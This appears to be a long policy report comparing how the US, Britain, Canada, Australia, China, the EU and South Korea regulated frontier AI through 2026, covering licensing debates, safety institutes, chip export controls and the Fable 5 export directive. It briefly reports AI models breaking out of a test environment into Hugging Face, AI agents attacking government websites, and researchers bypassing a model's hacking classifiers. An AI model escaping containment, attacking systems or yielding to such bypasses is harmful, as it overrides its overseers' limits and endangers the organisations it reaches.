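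The government tabled an amendment to that bill on 19 October. Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats* described its aim as understanding how AI security incidents happen and preventing repeats, with regulations and a consultation to follow. *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* (Smith, 2026), a hostile account, presents the amendment as much stronger. On that reading, a developer anywhere in the world could count as a critical supplier if, say, a British energy company used its model. Ministers could then inspect the developer, require tests and impose sanctions if it refused. Even then, the developer would not need permission before releasing a model, so the amendment would not amount to licensing.

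In November a cross-party committee of MPs found that Britain still had no legislative framework for frontier AI. The Business, Innovation, Science and Trade Committee's *Guardrails for growth* (2026) lists ten gaps, including no legal right to examine a model, no duty to report incidents and no power to halt a release. The committee wanted developers to have a statutory duty to prevent harm. Seven of its eleven members, including the chair, Liam Byrne, were Labour MPs, so ministers were under pressure from their own party to do what its manifesto had promised.

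They declined, and on 6 December the business secretary, Jonathan Reynolds, said it was "not as easy" as passing a law and seeing the risks disappear (Corbett, 2026, *UK cannot pass a law to make AI risks go away*). He opposed a legal requirement for independent testing of models before release and warned that Britain might lose access to the best ones (Constantin, 2026, *Reynolds says UK AI law is ‘not something any one country could*). Byrne answered that Parliament can still set the terms for AI sold in Britain.

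The European Union offers some evidence on the danger Reynolds described, because it has a binding law for frontier models and Britain does not. Smith cites research from the Centre for the Governance of AI which found that, compared with the United States, companies delayed or withheld 7 per cent of models in Britain and 11 per cent in the EU. Even if the EU's AI Act caused the whole difference, it would have affected only about four models in every hundred, and other European laws probably account for some of those. But the EU is a far larger market, and a developer willing to accept its rules might not accept Britain's.

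Constantin noted that officials also feared the AI Security Institute could lose its early access to American models if a new regulator were created. British ministers had presented the institute in 2023 as a first step towards regulation, but it depends on the goodwill of companies, and protecting that goodwill has become a reason not to regulate them.

### Canada's bill and Australia's guardrails

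Justin Trudeau's government introduced Canada's Artificial Intelligence and Data Act in June 2022, long before he left office, as part of a larger bill on privacy. The act would have required companies to assess and reduce the risks of "high-impact" AI systems, but not to obtain a licence. Fines for the worst offences would have reached C$25 million or 5 per cent of worldwide revenue, and a minister could have ordered a company to stop using a system that posed a serious risk of imminent harm.

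The bill died on 6 January 2025, when Trudeau announced that he would resign and had Parliament prorogued, which ended the session and all unfinished government bills. The House of Commons can revive a bill after a prorogation, but Trudeau's successor, Mark Carney, called an election before the House sat again. Carney's Liberals won in April, so the party that had written the bill remained in government. In June, his AI minister, Evan Solomon, said Canada had put too much emphasis on warnings and regulation, and that the old bill would not return as it was.

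The prorogation was the immediate cause of the bill's failure, but the bill was already in trouble. It had entered committee in April 2023, and members had still not finished reviewing it 20 months later. Critics complained that the government had left the definition of a high-impact system to later regulations, and ministers had to propose long amendments to their own text. The Canadian institute, which opened eight weeks before the prorogation, continued under Carney and later received more money.

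Australia is the best test because its governing party did not change. In September 2024 Ed Husic, the industry minister in Anthony Albanese's Labor government, proposed ten mandatory guardrails for AI in high-risk settings and for advanced general-purpose models. Developers would have had to manage risks, test their models, keep records and allow human oversight. The tenth guardrail was a conformity assessment, in which the developer, an outside body or a regulator would certify compliance before a product went on sale. Certification by a regulator would have been close to licensing.

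Voters re-elected Labor in May 2025 with a larger majority, and the party could pass a bill through the Senate with only the Greens' support. But Albanese dropped Husic from the cabinet after the election and made Tim Ayres industry minister. In August the Productivity Commission, the government's economic advisory body, recommended pausing the guardrails until officials had checked whether existing laws left any gaps. It estimated that AI could add more than A$116 billion to the economy over a decade.

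On 25 November 2025 the Australian government announced an AI safety institute with a budget of A$29.9 million. A week later it published a National AI Plan that relied on existing laws and left out the proposed mandatory guardrails. The change of minister may have mattered, since Husic kept arguing for an AI law after he left the cabinet. But the government had the same prime minister and more seats than before, so it could have chosen to keep the proposal.

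| Country | Binding measure | Change in power | Result | Institute |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| United States | Reporting duty in force, permanent rule in draft | Democratic to Republican president, January 2025 | Revoked | Kept and renamed twice |
| Britain | Bill promised by Labour | Conservative to Labour, July 2024; new Labour leader, 2026 | Not introduced by December 2026 | Kept and renamed |
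| Canada | Bill in committee | New Liberal prime minister, March 2025 | Died in January 2025 | Kept |
| Australia | Proposal for mandatory guardrails | None | Dropped in December 2025 | Announced in November 2025 |

The United States is the only case in which a new party took office and repealed its predecessor's rule. Changes of government at home do not explain Labour's delay in Britain or Labor's retreat in Australia.

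The four countries did not decide independently, however. The Guardian reported that British ministers delayed their bill to stay in step with Trump. If so, an American election held back British legislation. Canada and Australia also trade heavily with the United States and buy its AI services, and both retreated from binding rules after Trump took office. The Australian government publicly cited productivity and existing law, so the evidence for American influence is weaker there. A supporter of the electoral explanation could reasonably argue that the 2024 American election did more damage to binding rules in Britain, Canada and Australia than any of their own elections did.

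### Why the institutes lasted

*The End Of The Beginning For AI Policy* (Leicht, 2024), written a month after Trump's victory, argued that campaigners had pushed for binding rules too early and should have put more effort into institutes. A rule against a future danger costs companies money immediately but prevents a disaster only years later, so a new government can repeal it without many people noticing. Institutes provoke less opposition, as Wilson's scheme would also predict.

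An institute is also easier to adapt than a rule. Kyle and Lutnick each renamed an institute and changed its priorities by announcement, and the testing continued. Renaming a reporting duty would not have satisfied a company that objected to reporting. CAISI also renegotiated its agreements with OpenAI and Anthropic to suit the Trump administration.

A minister who closed the British institute would also lose a technical team that took three years to recruit and would be hard to replace. When AI agents began attacking government websites that summer, ministers already had specialists to ask. This expertise makes an institute useful to politicians who disagree about regulation, including those who would rather not regulate at all.

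Leicht expected Trump's victory to threaten both the order and the American institute's power and reach. He was right about the order and partly right about the institute, which kept its testing role but lost a new director within days and stopped publishing evaluations for a time. The institute's flexibility allowed it to survive, but because no statute protects it, a president can also use that flexibility to severely weaken it.

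His case for institutes depends on his stated assumption that danger will grow fairly smoothly and governments will get warnings along the way. They could then use their institutes' expertise to write good rules in time. If the first serious warning were a catastrophe, a well-staffed institute without powers would have been a poor substitute for a law.

### What the 2026 midterms changed

Democrats won both houses of Congress on 3 November 2026. Early counts in *What the 'Blue Wave' in the 2026 U.S. midterm election means* (Franzen, 2026) show that they took at least seven Senate seats and more than two dozen House districts from Republicans. From January 2027 they will chair the committees and be able to subpoena witnesses and documents (Bracy, 2026, *Democratic midterm wins set stage for tougher tech and AI scrutiny*). They could use that power, without passing any law, to learn the results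 of CAISI's unpublished tests and how the administration responded.

Rijo (2026) judges in *Democrats win Congress* that the election result also upset Republican plans to override state AI laws. A moratorium alone, like the one proposed in 2025, now has little chance of passing. A deal like the one Trahan and Obernolte proposed is still possible, but Democrats can demand more in return. Maria Cantwell, the senior Democrat on the Senate Commerce Committee, opposes overriding state laws with a weak federal standard and has called for independent testing.

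Hashim (2026), in *What the blue tsunami means for AI policy*, thought strong AI legislation had become much more likely, though he did not think AI had decided many votes outside local races and ballot measures. On the morning after the election, he estimated that Democrats could hold as many as 56 Senate seats and 261 House seats. That would leave them four votes short of the 60 usually needed to end a Senate debate. Overriding a Trump veto would take two-thirds of each chamber, or 67 senators and 290 representatives, so they would need at least 11 Republicans in the Senate and 29 in the House.

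Democrats had not united behind licensing either. When Roll Call surveyed the bills in Congress in September, neither party had agreed on a plan. Hakeem Jeffries, the House Democratic leader, cited Trahan's bill, which relies mainly on published safety frameworks, as an example of the party's work. Ted Lieu, another senior House Democrat, was promoting a bill with the Republican Nathaniel Moran that would require a "kill switch" in powerful models and let the Department of Homeland Security order dangerous ones shut down. That bill would not require developers to get the government's approval before releasing a model.

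## Does rivalry with China explain the refusal to license?

Rivalry with China better explains which controls governments chose than why they refused to license. American officials have argued since early 2025 that rules on developers would give China the lead in AI. Yet China vets chatbots before companies may offer them to the public, and the European Union and South Korea have passed binding laws on large models. None of the three requires permission to train a model or caps the computation used. The United States does have a strict licensing system for sales of advanced chips to China.

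### Why a lead might be worth protecting

According to the competition argument, a country that slows its own developers loses ground to one that does not. How much it loses depends on whether officials license releases or training runs. Suppose American developers are six months ahead of Chinese ones, and officials take a month to review each finished model before its release. If developers keep working on the next model during the review, customers get every model a month late and the lead in products shrinks once, to five months. If developers instead need permission before each training run, and each run builds on the one before, the delays add up. With two runs a year and a month's wait for each, a rival that never waits gains two months a year and catches up in three years.

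Supporters of the argument think losing the lead to China would be a disaster. Chatham House, a London think tank, describes the prize as AI so capable that the winner would gain a strategic advantage no rival could match. Supporters also argue that licensing in the United States would leave much of the danger in place. If it stopped an American company from building a model that can design a biological weapon, a Chinese company could build one six months later, and the United States would have given up its lead for a short delay.

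Both countries might be better off if both held back, but neither could be sure the other was. Chatham House doubts they will agree on a way to check. It expects China to reject inspections that give outsiders access to confidential model weights, and it sees no incentive for the United States to bind its companies by treaty when it could regulate them at home.

This is a serious argument against licensing training runs, but it is weaker against other kinds of licence. As Gladstone argued, a licence that required developers to secure their models might even protect the lead, because a rival that can steal the weights can catch up without training its own model.

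### From the pause letter to the Action Plan

In April 2023, Eric Schmidt, Google's former chief executive, opposed the Future of Life Institute's proposed six-month pause because he thought it would benefit China. Two months later, the researchers Helen Toner, Jenny Xiao and Jeffrey Ding replied in *Foreign Affairs* that regulation would not end America's lead. They wrote that China's language models were well behind, and that their developers relied on American research and already faced strict rules at home.

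The Chinese company DeepSeek weakened the first part of that reply on 20 January 2025, when it published the weights of R1, a model that roughly matched OpenAI's o1 on mathematics and programming tests. A week later the chipmaker Nvidia lost almost $600 billion in market value in a day, and President Trump called DeepSeek a "wake-up call" for American industry. Trump had ended the federal reporting duty by revoking Executive Order 14110 on the day R1 came out, but DeepSeek did not cause this, since his party had promised the revocation six months earlier.

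At the Paris summit on 11 February, Vice President JD Vance told other governments that overregulation would deter innovators from taking risks (Adamson and Madhani, 2025, *Vance rails against ‘excessive’ regulation at Paris AI summit*). He credited America's lead to its "open regulatory environment" and said the administration planned to keep that lead, according to VOA, the US government's broadcaster. In the same speech, he also promised to protect American AI and chips from theft, in a passage about authoritarian governments that The American Bazaar quoted.

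In July 2025 the competition argument became the basis of federal policy. The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) opens with Trump's statement that national security requires "unquestioned and unchallenged global technological dominance". At the launch he described the competition with China as "a fight that will define the 21st century", according to DIGIT. The plan's first recommendations are to remove "red tape", including by having federal agencies consider a state's AI rules when awarding AI money. Despite this emphasis on competition, the plan kept government testing, which does not delay developers. CSIS points out that it calls for the government to lead in testing frontier models for national security risks, and for research on controlling AI systems.

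### Where the timing does not fit

Rivalry with China was already intense when licensing had its best chance in Washington. The United States had restricted chip sales to China in October 2022, seven months before Sam Altman asked senators for a licensing agency and several of them agreed. Josh Hawley, who co-wrote the licensing framework of September 2023, is among the Senate's harshest critics of China. Just after DeepSeek's success, he introduced a bill to ban imports of AI technology from China and exports to it. He evidently thought the United States could license its own AI companies and still compete with China.

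Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, similarly called the Paris summit a "missed opportunity" and wanted the next one to deal with both the risks of AI and "the need for democracies to keep the lead". His company later supported California's SB 53. Someone can believe in the race with China and still want binding rules, so that belief alone does not explain the refusal to license.

The United States' refusal to sign the Paris declaration is limited evidence that rivalry with China was not its only reason for resisting AI commitments. More than 60 countries, including China, signed the declaration, which pledged to make AI safe, inclusive and trustworthy. It carried no penalties, so signing would not have slowed American developers while Chinese ones raced ahead. Washington may have disliked the language on inclusion, or international AI governance in general. Britain also refused, saying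 that the text lacked practical clarity on global governance and did not deal adequately with national security, and that its decision was "not about the U.S." China's signature proves little about its intentions, since the pledge did not bind it either.

### China's filing system

In July 2023 the Cyberspace Administration of China, which regulates the internet, and six other agencies issued the Interim Measures for the Management of Generative AI Services, which took effect on 15 August. A company offering the public a service that could influence opinion or mobilise people must carry out a security assessment and file its algorithm with the government. In practice this requirement covers almost any general-purpose chatbot.

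The company first tests its own service, largely against a technical standard published in February 2024. The standard lists 31 risks and requires a bank of at least 2,000 test questions. Testers draw 1,000 of these at random, and at least 90 per cent of the answers must be acceptable. The model must also refuse at least 95 per cent of a sample of forbidden questions, and no more than 5 per cent of a sample it should answer, such as ordinary questions about Chinese history and politics. The company then submits its results to the provincial internet regulator, which can test the service itself before passing the file to the national regulator. The national regulator publishes a list of services that have completed the process, which contained 302 services by the end of 2024.

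China's system is formally one of registration. Chinese law distinguishes a filing from a licence, and the rules on algorithms let a company file up to ten working days after launching a service. In practice, companies offering large models to the public wait until the regulator accepts their filing. Baidu unveiled its chatbot, Ernie Bot, in March 2023 but opened it to everyone only on 31 August, when the first group of companies got clearance. The delay was partly because the rules were still being written. Even so, the Chinese system is closer to licensing releases than anything in American or European law, and it meets the definition of de facto licensing.

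China's rules do not cover what Gladstone wanted to license. The 31 risks mainly concern political content, discrimination, unfair business practices, and violations of privacy and other personal rights, so a model could pass without anyone checking whether it can help build a biological weapon. Companies can also train a model, use it internally or sell it only abroad without filing first, and the measures set no compute threshold.

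Competition seems to have influenced China's rules on generative AI. The April 2023 draft required AI-generated content to be true and accurate, and it set fines. The final version asked companies to take effective measures to improve accuracy, dropped the specific fines, explicitly exempted services not offered to the Chinese public, and added language on encouraging innovation. The government loosened rules that might have slowed development but kept its control over chatbot output for Chinese citizens.

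China had been vetting chatbots before public release for 17 months when DeepSeek produced R1, but it did not require approval for training. American opponents of licensing often describe China as a competitor without such burdens, which is accurate only for training. China's example shows that a country competing in AI can make companies wait for approval to launch. It does not show that Chinese developers would have kept up if they had also needed approval for each training run.

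### How Europe's rules survived

European governments made their own competition argument in November 2023, during the last weeks of negotiation over the AI Act. The European Parliament wanted binding duties for every foundation model, the term then used for general-purpose models. In a joint paper, France, Germany and Italy proposed codes of conduct for developers instead, at first without penalties. Mistral, a promising French start-up, and Germany's Aleph Alpha had both warned that strict rules would hold them back.

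Chatham House judges that France and Germany succeeded in weakening the requirements. The compromise of December 2023 did narrow their scope, applying the heavier duties only to models posing a "systemic risk", which regulators presume above 10^25 FLOP. But France, Germany and Italy had wanted no binding duties on the models at all, and they lost that argument. Competition therefore weakened the European rules without stopping them, and the three governments were at least as worried about American companies as about Chinese ones.

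Every provider of a general-purpose model must draw up technical documentation, adopt a copyright policy and publish a summary of its training content, according to the European Commission's *General-purpose AI obligations under the AI Act*. A provider whose model crosses the systemic-risk threshold also has heavier duties, though it can argue that the model poses no systemic risk.

The act leaves the details to a Code of Practice, published in July 2025. The code is voluntary, but a company that does not sign it still has to show in some other way that it meets its duties under the act. OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and Mistral signed. Meta refused, and xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security.

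The European Commission's *Safety & Security Chapter* requires a signatory to finalise its safety framework within four weeks of notifying the Commission and at least two weeks before release. The signatory must also complete a full risk assessment before release and, by the day the model goes on sale, give the AI Office, the Commission's enforcement body, a report explaining why the remaining risk is acceptable. A company acting in good faith can send the full report up to 15 business days later if it provides an interim one. An official may therefore read the full justification for releasing a model three weeks after customers have started using it, whereas a licence would require the official to read it before release.

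After release, the deadline for reporting a serious incident depends on the harm. A company has two days if its model seriously disrupted critical infrastructure, five for a major cybersecurity breach, ten for a death, and 15 for serious injury or damage to property.

### Enforcement since August 2026

The Commission gained its enforcement powers on 2 August 2026. Its evaluation unit had 36 staff, according to *EU AI Act enforcement starts Sunday with a 36-person team* (Stan, 2026). The experts who led the drafting of the safety chapter had recommended 100 staff for the AI safety unit. They had assumed only about 5 to 15 providers would have the heavier duties, and warned that hundreds of models might cross the threshold within a few years unless the Commission changed it.

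On 24 August the AI Office sent its first formal requests for information, with extra questions for providers of systemic-risk models, according to Mätzler's *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*. Henna Virkkunen, the commissioner for technology, said the Commission wanted to know how companies prevent people or AI from stealing their models and how much access they give to outside evaluators. She would not name the companies, Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reported. If a company does not answer, the Commission can send a second request and then fine it. The Commission can also evaluate a model itself or ask for specific changes.

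Incidents involving AI agents soon tested these powers. In July, OpenAI had confirmed that two of its models broke into the AI platform Hugging Face from a test environment. On 11 September a Commission spokesman told developers to "get their house in order" and said that the Commission could recall a model in extreme cases. The Commission had never before publicly mentioned a recall in connection with specific incidents, according to *EU droht KI-Anbietern mit Modell-Rückruf* (Cornelißen, 2026). By late November it had asked OpenAI and Anthropic for more information about their incidents, including how they had changed their safety practices (Uuk, 2026, *The EU AI Act Newsletter #115*). Campaigners and researchers wanted it to go further and use evaluations, fines and removal from the market if necessary. They also complained that the strictest duties depended on what companies reported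 about themselves, and asked for the capacity to check figures such as the computation used.

Four months is too short to conclude that the Commission will never use its strongest powers. But the EU kept the frontier rules on schedule while delaying others. According to 高 (2026), in *欧盟AI监管进入“实质执法”阶段*, the amending law known as the AI Omnibus postponed the rules for stand-alone high-risk systems to December 2027 and those for high-risk AI built into regulated products to August 2028. European leaders had promised to cut red tape to make the economy more competitive. If fear of falling behind had driven every decision, the rules on the most advanced models would have been an obvious candidate for delay too.

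The frontier rules may have survived partly because most of the companies they cover are American. Mistral is among the very few European developers large enough for those rules to matter, while the high-risk rules apply to thousands of European businesses that use AI in areas such as hiring and education.

### South Korea's mild law

South Korea's National Assembly passed the AI Basic Act in December 2024, and it took effect on 22 January 2026. South Korea adopted this binding law even though its government wants the country to become one of the world's three leading AI powers, which suggests that competition does not rule out binding laws.

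Much of the act promotes the industry. Its safety duties apply to systems trained with at least 10^26 FLOP, and the implementing decree narrows them to systems that also use the most advanced technology and could seriously affect people's lives, safety or basic rights. Developers must identify, assess and reduce risks throughout the system's life, set up a process to monitor and handle safety incidents, and report the results to the science ministry. Separate provisions require companies to label AI-generated content and provide human oversight in high-impact uses such as medicine and lending.

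The maximum fine is 30 million won, about $20,000, and the ministry promised not to impose fines for at least the first year. It can fine a company for leaving out a required notice, failing to appoint a local representative or disobeying a ministry order, but not directly for a poor risk assessment. The fine is trivial for a company spending hundreds of millions of dollars on a model, so the ministry's power to order a company to stop or correct a violation matters more.

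No Korean developer was publicly known to have trained a model near 10^26 FLOP when the law took effect, so the law's safety duties would apply to foreign companies first. A country trying to catch up could therefore adopt a binding rule that put little initial burden on its own developers.

### Binding, but without permission to train

All three jurisdictions bind developers, but only China makes them wait for approval, and only before a public release.

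| Jurisdiction | What the rules cover | Permission to train? | Permission to release? | Cap on computation? |
| --- | --- | --- | --- | --- |
| China | Generative AI services offered to the Chinese public | No | Yes, in practice | No |
| European Union | General-purpose models, with heavier duties above 10^25 FLOP | No | No, though the Commission can restrict or recall a model | No |
| South Korea | Safety duties from 10^26 FLOP | No | No, though the ministry can order a company to stop a violation | No |

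These cases show that a country can adopt binding rules while competing in AI. Competition may still prevent governments from licensing or capping training, since none of the three has tried either. Even Britain, Canada and Australia, which have little chance of beating the United States or China to the most capable models, do not license training. Hope of winning the race cannot explain their restraint, but a wish for American investment and access to American models might. Chatham House thinks concern about access has made many smaller countries less willing to adopt strict rules.

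### The licences America did adopt

Since October 2022 American companies have needed a government licence to sell the most advanced AI chips to China, and officials at first presumed they should refuse most applications. Jake Sullivan, President Biden's national security adviser, had explained the aim a month earlier, saying that the United States had to keep "as large of a lead as possible" in such technologies.

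Officials decide which chips to restrict mainly by a measure called total processing performance:

total processing performance = trillions of operations per second × bits per number

Nvidia's A100 performs 312 trillion operations per second on 16-bit numbers, so it scores 312 × 16 = 4,992, just above the limit of 4,800. The first version of the rule restricted a chip only if it could also exchange data with other chips at 600 gigabytes per second or more. Nvidia responded by selling China the H800, a version of its faster H100 chip that exchanged data more slowly. DeepSeek used 2,048 H800s to train the model on which it built R1. In October 2023 the Commerce Department dropped the connection test, which restricted the H800 as well. Nvidia then designed the H20, which scores only 148 × 16 = 2,368.

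The controls were expensive, and the industry opposed them. In July 2023 the Semiconductor Industry Association urged the government not to add more. When the Trump administration required a licence for the H20 chip too, in April 2025, Nvidia took a charge of $4.5 billion on chips and orders it could no longer use, about 250 times the roughly $18 million in fees that a licence for one training run might cost. Both administrations were clearly willing to make one of America's most valuable companies lose money and apply for permission when they saw a rival as the danger.

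The president's existing authority over exports made the chip controls possible, but officials used it because they wanted to hold China back. They used it again for the same reason in the short-lived rule on exporting model weights.

Rivalry with China does not reliably predict how strict the controls will be. Biden's advisers wanted to beat China by withholding chips, but in August 2025 the Trump administration agreed to let Nvidia sell the H20 there in return for 15 per cent of the revenue. In December Trump said he would also allow sales of the H200, which has a total processing performance of almost 16,000. Officials argued that selling chips would help the United States beat China by keeping Chinese developers dependent on American technology.

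Rivalry better predicts whom a government will restrict. American chip controls limit foreign buyers, Europe's frontier rules mostly bind American companies, and no known Korean model reaches South Korea's threshold. China restricts its own companies more than the others do, but mainly over what their chatbots can say to the public. Each government regulated AI in a way that left its own developers largely free to train more capable models. A government that feared a catastrophe from its own developers would have had a reason to accept somewhat slower progress, whatever its rivals did.

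## Can a dangerous model push a government from voluntary testing to approving releases?

In 2026 a dangerous model pushed the United States government most of the way from voluntary testing to approving releases. Anthropic limited access to its Mythos model in April because it was skilled at hacking. By the end of June the Commerce Department had forced two newer Anthropic models off the market, and OpenAI had agreed to offer its next model only to about 20 companies that officials had approved. Congress had not passed a licensing law, and the White House denied that companies needed its permission.

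These events test the claim that governments held back from stricter rules because nobody had shown a danger. NTIA gave roughly that reason in 2024 when it advised against restricting open weights, and Governor Newsom asked for evidence-based rules when he vetoed SB 1047. If a lack of evidence was the main obstacle, officials should have become much stricter once they had evidence of danger.

### Disasters and the laws that follow them

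In political science, a focusing event is one that draws attention to a neglected problem. Thomas Birkland, who studied earthquakes, oil spills and nuclear accidents, described such events as sudden and uncommon. They do harm or show that greater harm could happen later, and officials and the public learn of them at almost the same time.

American drug law shows how disasters can lead to licensing. In 1937 a medicine called Elixir Sulfanilamide killed about 100 people, and the next year Congress required companies to show that a new drug was safe before selling it. The Food and Drug Administration (FDA) had 60 days to object, and if it did nothing the drug could go on sale. Congress replaced this veto with a licence in 1962, after thalidomide had caused severe birth defects in thousands of children, mostly outside the United States. Companies then had to wait for the agency's approval before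 selling a new drug. Both times, legislators were already working on a drug bill when the disaster happened.

Mythos was an unusual focusing event, because there had been no disaster and the warning came from the company that built the model.

### The order President Trump first refused to sign

Fortune (2026) reported that Anthropic restricted access to Mythos because it feared hackers could use the model to attack critical infrastructure. Anthropic gave selected organisations access through Project Glasswing so they could find and repair flaws in their own software.

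Some officials compared the oversight they had in mind to an "FDA for AI", according to Lennett's *Trump Signs Previously Shelved AI Executive Order* (2026). But by 8 May the administration was preparing an order that would not require government approval for models, as Bloomberg Government's *US Prepares AI Security Order That Omits Mandatory Model Tests* (2026) reported.

The White House invited company heads to a signing ceremony on 21 May and cancelled it about three hours beforehand, when some of them were already flying to Washington. *AI Governance by Phone Call* (Frazier and Rozenshtein, 2026) attributes the cancellation largely to David Sacks, who was the president's AI adviser until March. Sacks reportedly warned President Trump that voluntary review could become de facto licensing, slow American developers and give China the lead. Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg also lobbied against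 the order. Trump told reporters, "I didn't like certain aspects of it," and said he did not want to endanger America's lead.

The industry was divided, and Anthropic and OpenAI had both indicated that they favoured voluntary vetting. Trump's supporters were also divided. Days earlier, Steve Bannon and more than 60 other conservatives had urged him to make testing mandatory.

Accounts differ on whether the cancelled draft made the review mandatory. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* describes a mandatory 90-day review that the final order replaced with a voluntary one. Lennett describes both versions as voluntary. The full draft, published in Gizmodo's *Here's the Executive Order on AI That Gave Trump Cold Feet*, supports Lennett. It called the framework voluntary and contained the same clause against licensing as the final order. The main change to the review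 was a cut in its maximum length from 90 days to 30.

### What Executive Order 14409 allows

Trump signed the order, *Promoting Advanced Artificial Intelligence Innovation and Security* (Federal Register, 2026), on 2 June. Under it, the director of the National Security Agency uses a classified test of hacking ability to decide which models count as "covered frontier models". A developer may ask whether its unfinished model qualifies. The developer may then give the government access for up to 30 days before releasing the model to other "trusted partners", which the developer and the government choose together. The public may wait longer than 30 days, because that period ends when the partners get the model.

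The shorter period makes the government's work easier because officials have fewer models to review at once. Frazier and Rozenshtein cite Neil Chilson, of the Abundance Institute, as observing that companies had recently released six models in three months. At that rate, officials would have about six models to examine at any time under a 90-day review, compared with two under a 30-day review.

Section 3(c) of the order provides that nothing in section 3 authorizes a "mandatory governmental licensing, preclearance, or permitting requirement" for developing or releasing new models. Officials therefore cannot rely on section 3 to require a licence, but the clause does not limit their powers under other laws. The order also creates no rights that a company could enforce in court. The legal publication Just Security argued that the administration could not lawfully have imposed licensing by order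 anyway, unless it invoked an existing statute or Congress passed a new one.

Commentators disagreed about how much the order would do. Senator Bernie Sanders said it did almost nothing to protect Americans, and CSIS's *New Light-Touch Trump AI Cyber Executive Order* treated it as evidence of technology executives' influence. Adam Thierer of the R Street Institute thought it could give officials more ways to control developers. Another analyst called the order de facto licensing when Trump signed it, and later wrote in the Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026) that events had proved this correct.

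### The export directive of 12 June

On 9 June Anthropic released two versions of the same model. Fable 5, for the general public, had classifiers that blocked requests connected with hacking, and only these safeguards kept its users from the model's full hacking ability. Mythos 5 had fewer safeguards and went only to a small number of Glasswing partners.

Amazon researchers then found a way past some of them. They got Fable to identify several software vulnerabilities and, in one case, to write code showing how to exploit one. On 12 June Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick sent Anthropic an "is informed" letter, which tells a particular company that it needs a licence for a particular export. According to Mayer Brown's *Commerce Department Extends Export Controls to Advanced AI Models* (2026), Anthropic needed a licence before giving access to either model to any foreign person anywhere in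 the world, including its own foreign employees in the United States.

The letter did not forbid Americans to use the models, but Anthropic could not reliably check nationality in real time, so it turned both models off for everyone. In *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), it objected that a narrow bypass did not justify recalling a product available to hundreds of millions of people. The same letter might have affected another developer much less if that developer could verify its customers' nationality and keep serving Americans.

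US officials and Anthropic gave different accounts of the danger. Dawn's *US saw risk of Anthropic models being diverted to foreign military intelligence* (2026) reported that Lutnick wrote that military intelligence services in countries such as China and Russia might use the models. Digital Today reported that an American official said Anthropic had refused to fix the vulnerabilities, and that Sacks said its chief executive, Dario Amodei, had rejected requests to fix them or halt the model. Anthropic said the letter gave no specific details and that officials had offered only verbal evidence. It reported in *Redeploying Fable 5* (2026) that several weaker models could find the same vulnerabilities and that every model it tested could write the same exploit.

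This is the marginal-risk argument that NTIA had applied to open weights, and it is strong if the tests were sound. Anthropic ran the tests and had an interest in the result, but it named the models, so other researchers could repeat the work. Officials could still reasonably have worried that if one method got past the safeguards within days, a better one might reach abilities that weaker models lacked. Anthropic itself expected that someone would eventually find a universal jailbreak, a method that defeats a model's safeguards across a wide range of tasks.

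The controls lasted 18 days. On 26 June Lutnick let selected American organisations use Mythos 5 again, and on 30 June he lifted the controls on both models. By then Anthropic had trained a new classifier that blocked the Amazon technique in more than 99 per cent of cases but also blocked harmless programming requests more often. It had also promised to give officials earlier access to new models and their safeguards, report serious jailbreaks quickly, and provide staff and computing power for government research. According to DW, Lutnick's letter tied the end of the restrictions to commitments by Anthropic, such as proactively detecting and dealing with security problems.

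### Is using a chatbot an export?

The directive relied on two provisions. Section 4817(b)(1) of the Export Control Reform Act of 2018 allows interim controls on emerging technologies essential to national security. Section 744.22(b) of the export regulations lets officials require a licence when an item might reach military intelligence users in certain countries. Lutnick applied both to every foreign person in every country, which Mayer Brown called unprecedented.

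It is also doubtful that a person who uses a model has received an export. The rules treat giving controlled technology or source code to a foreigner in the United States as an export to that person's country. But someone who types a question into Fable receives only an answer, not the weights or the code. The department had advised in 2009, 2011 and 2014 that remote use of cloud software was not an export, and companies had relied on that advice ever since. Congress was considering a bill to extend export controls to remote access, which suggests some legislators thought the department lacked this power.

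*Is Access to Fable an Export?*, an essay in the Harvard Law Review, considers the department's best reply, which is that access may in effect give away some of the technology through distillation, in which a rival asks a model a huge number of questions and trains its own model on the answers. The essay responds that a skilled programmer can partly reconstruct a program's source code from the version that customers run, yet the deemed-export rules exclude that version. The possibility of laborious copying has therefore not been enough to make something a controlled release.

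Four House members, two from each party, sent Lutnick twelve questions in a letter dated 18 June (2026). They asked what evidence the department had used, whether it had judged other companies' models by the same standard, and who could restore access. They also asked whether it had followed the 2018 act, which requires public notice and consultation between agencies before officials identify an emerging technology. In July Jeffrey Kessler, the official in charge of export controls, told a House committee that no interagency review had taken place and none was required, S&P Global (2026) reported.

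On 23 June Legion LegalTech, a customer with employees in Canada, sued to overturn the directive. Lutnick lifted the controls a week later, so the court had little time to rule while they were in force.

### OpenAI waits for GPT-5.6

Two White House offices asked OpenAI to limit the launch of GPT-5.6 after the company had been showing the model to officials for about a month. This was the first time the government had asked an American AI company to restrict a model before release, according to Axios' *Trump administration asks OpenAI to limit next model release* (2026).

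On 26 June OpenAI opened the model to about 20 companies. It had thought it might have to stagger the release but had not expected the government to approve each customer, according to Axios' *OpenAI releases powerful new GPT-5.6 model under restrictions* (2026). OpenAI judged that the model did not reach the "critical" level of hacking ability in its safety framework. The company wrote that this kind of process should not become "the long-term default", but accepted it as the quickest way to a general release.

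CAISI tested the model while OpenAI's technical staff stayed in Washington to answer questions. Sam Altman said the company had made "many changes" during the talks (Smillie, 2026, *Altman says OpenAI made ‘many changes’ during talks with U.S.*). On 7 July a source told Axios that the administration had given OpenAI a "green light". The public got the model two days later, 13 days after the limited launch.

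A White House official rejected the source's description. "No such permission is required or granted," the official said in Axios' *Scoop* (2026), adding that decisions about releases "rest entirely with the companies". The official cited the clause in Executive Order 14409 and described the order accurately. But the week before, Lutnick had written that his department had worked with Anthropic "to analyze and approve Fable 5", as quoted in Enterprise AI World's *Anthropic Enables the Redeployment of Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*.

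### A framework nobody could copy

The administration completed the order's review framework at the start of August but did not publish it. The order classified only the hacking benchmark and the threshold for covered models, but an official said the White House would not "broadcast" unclassified material to everyone, according to Axios' *White House finalizes AI framework behind closed doors* (2026). Companies that attended a meeting about the framework could not scan or photograph it, and some later relied on their memory of it.

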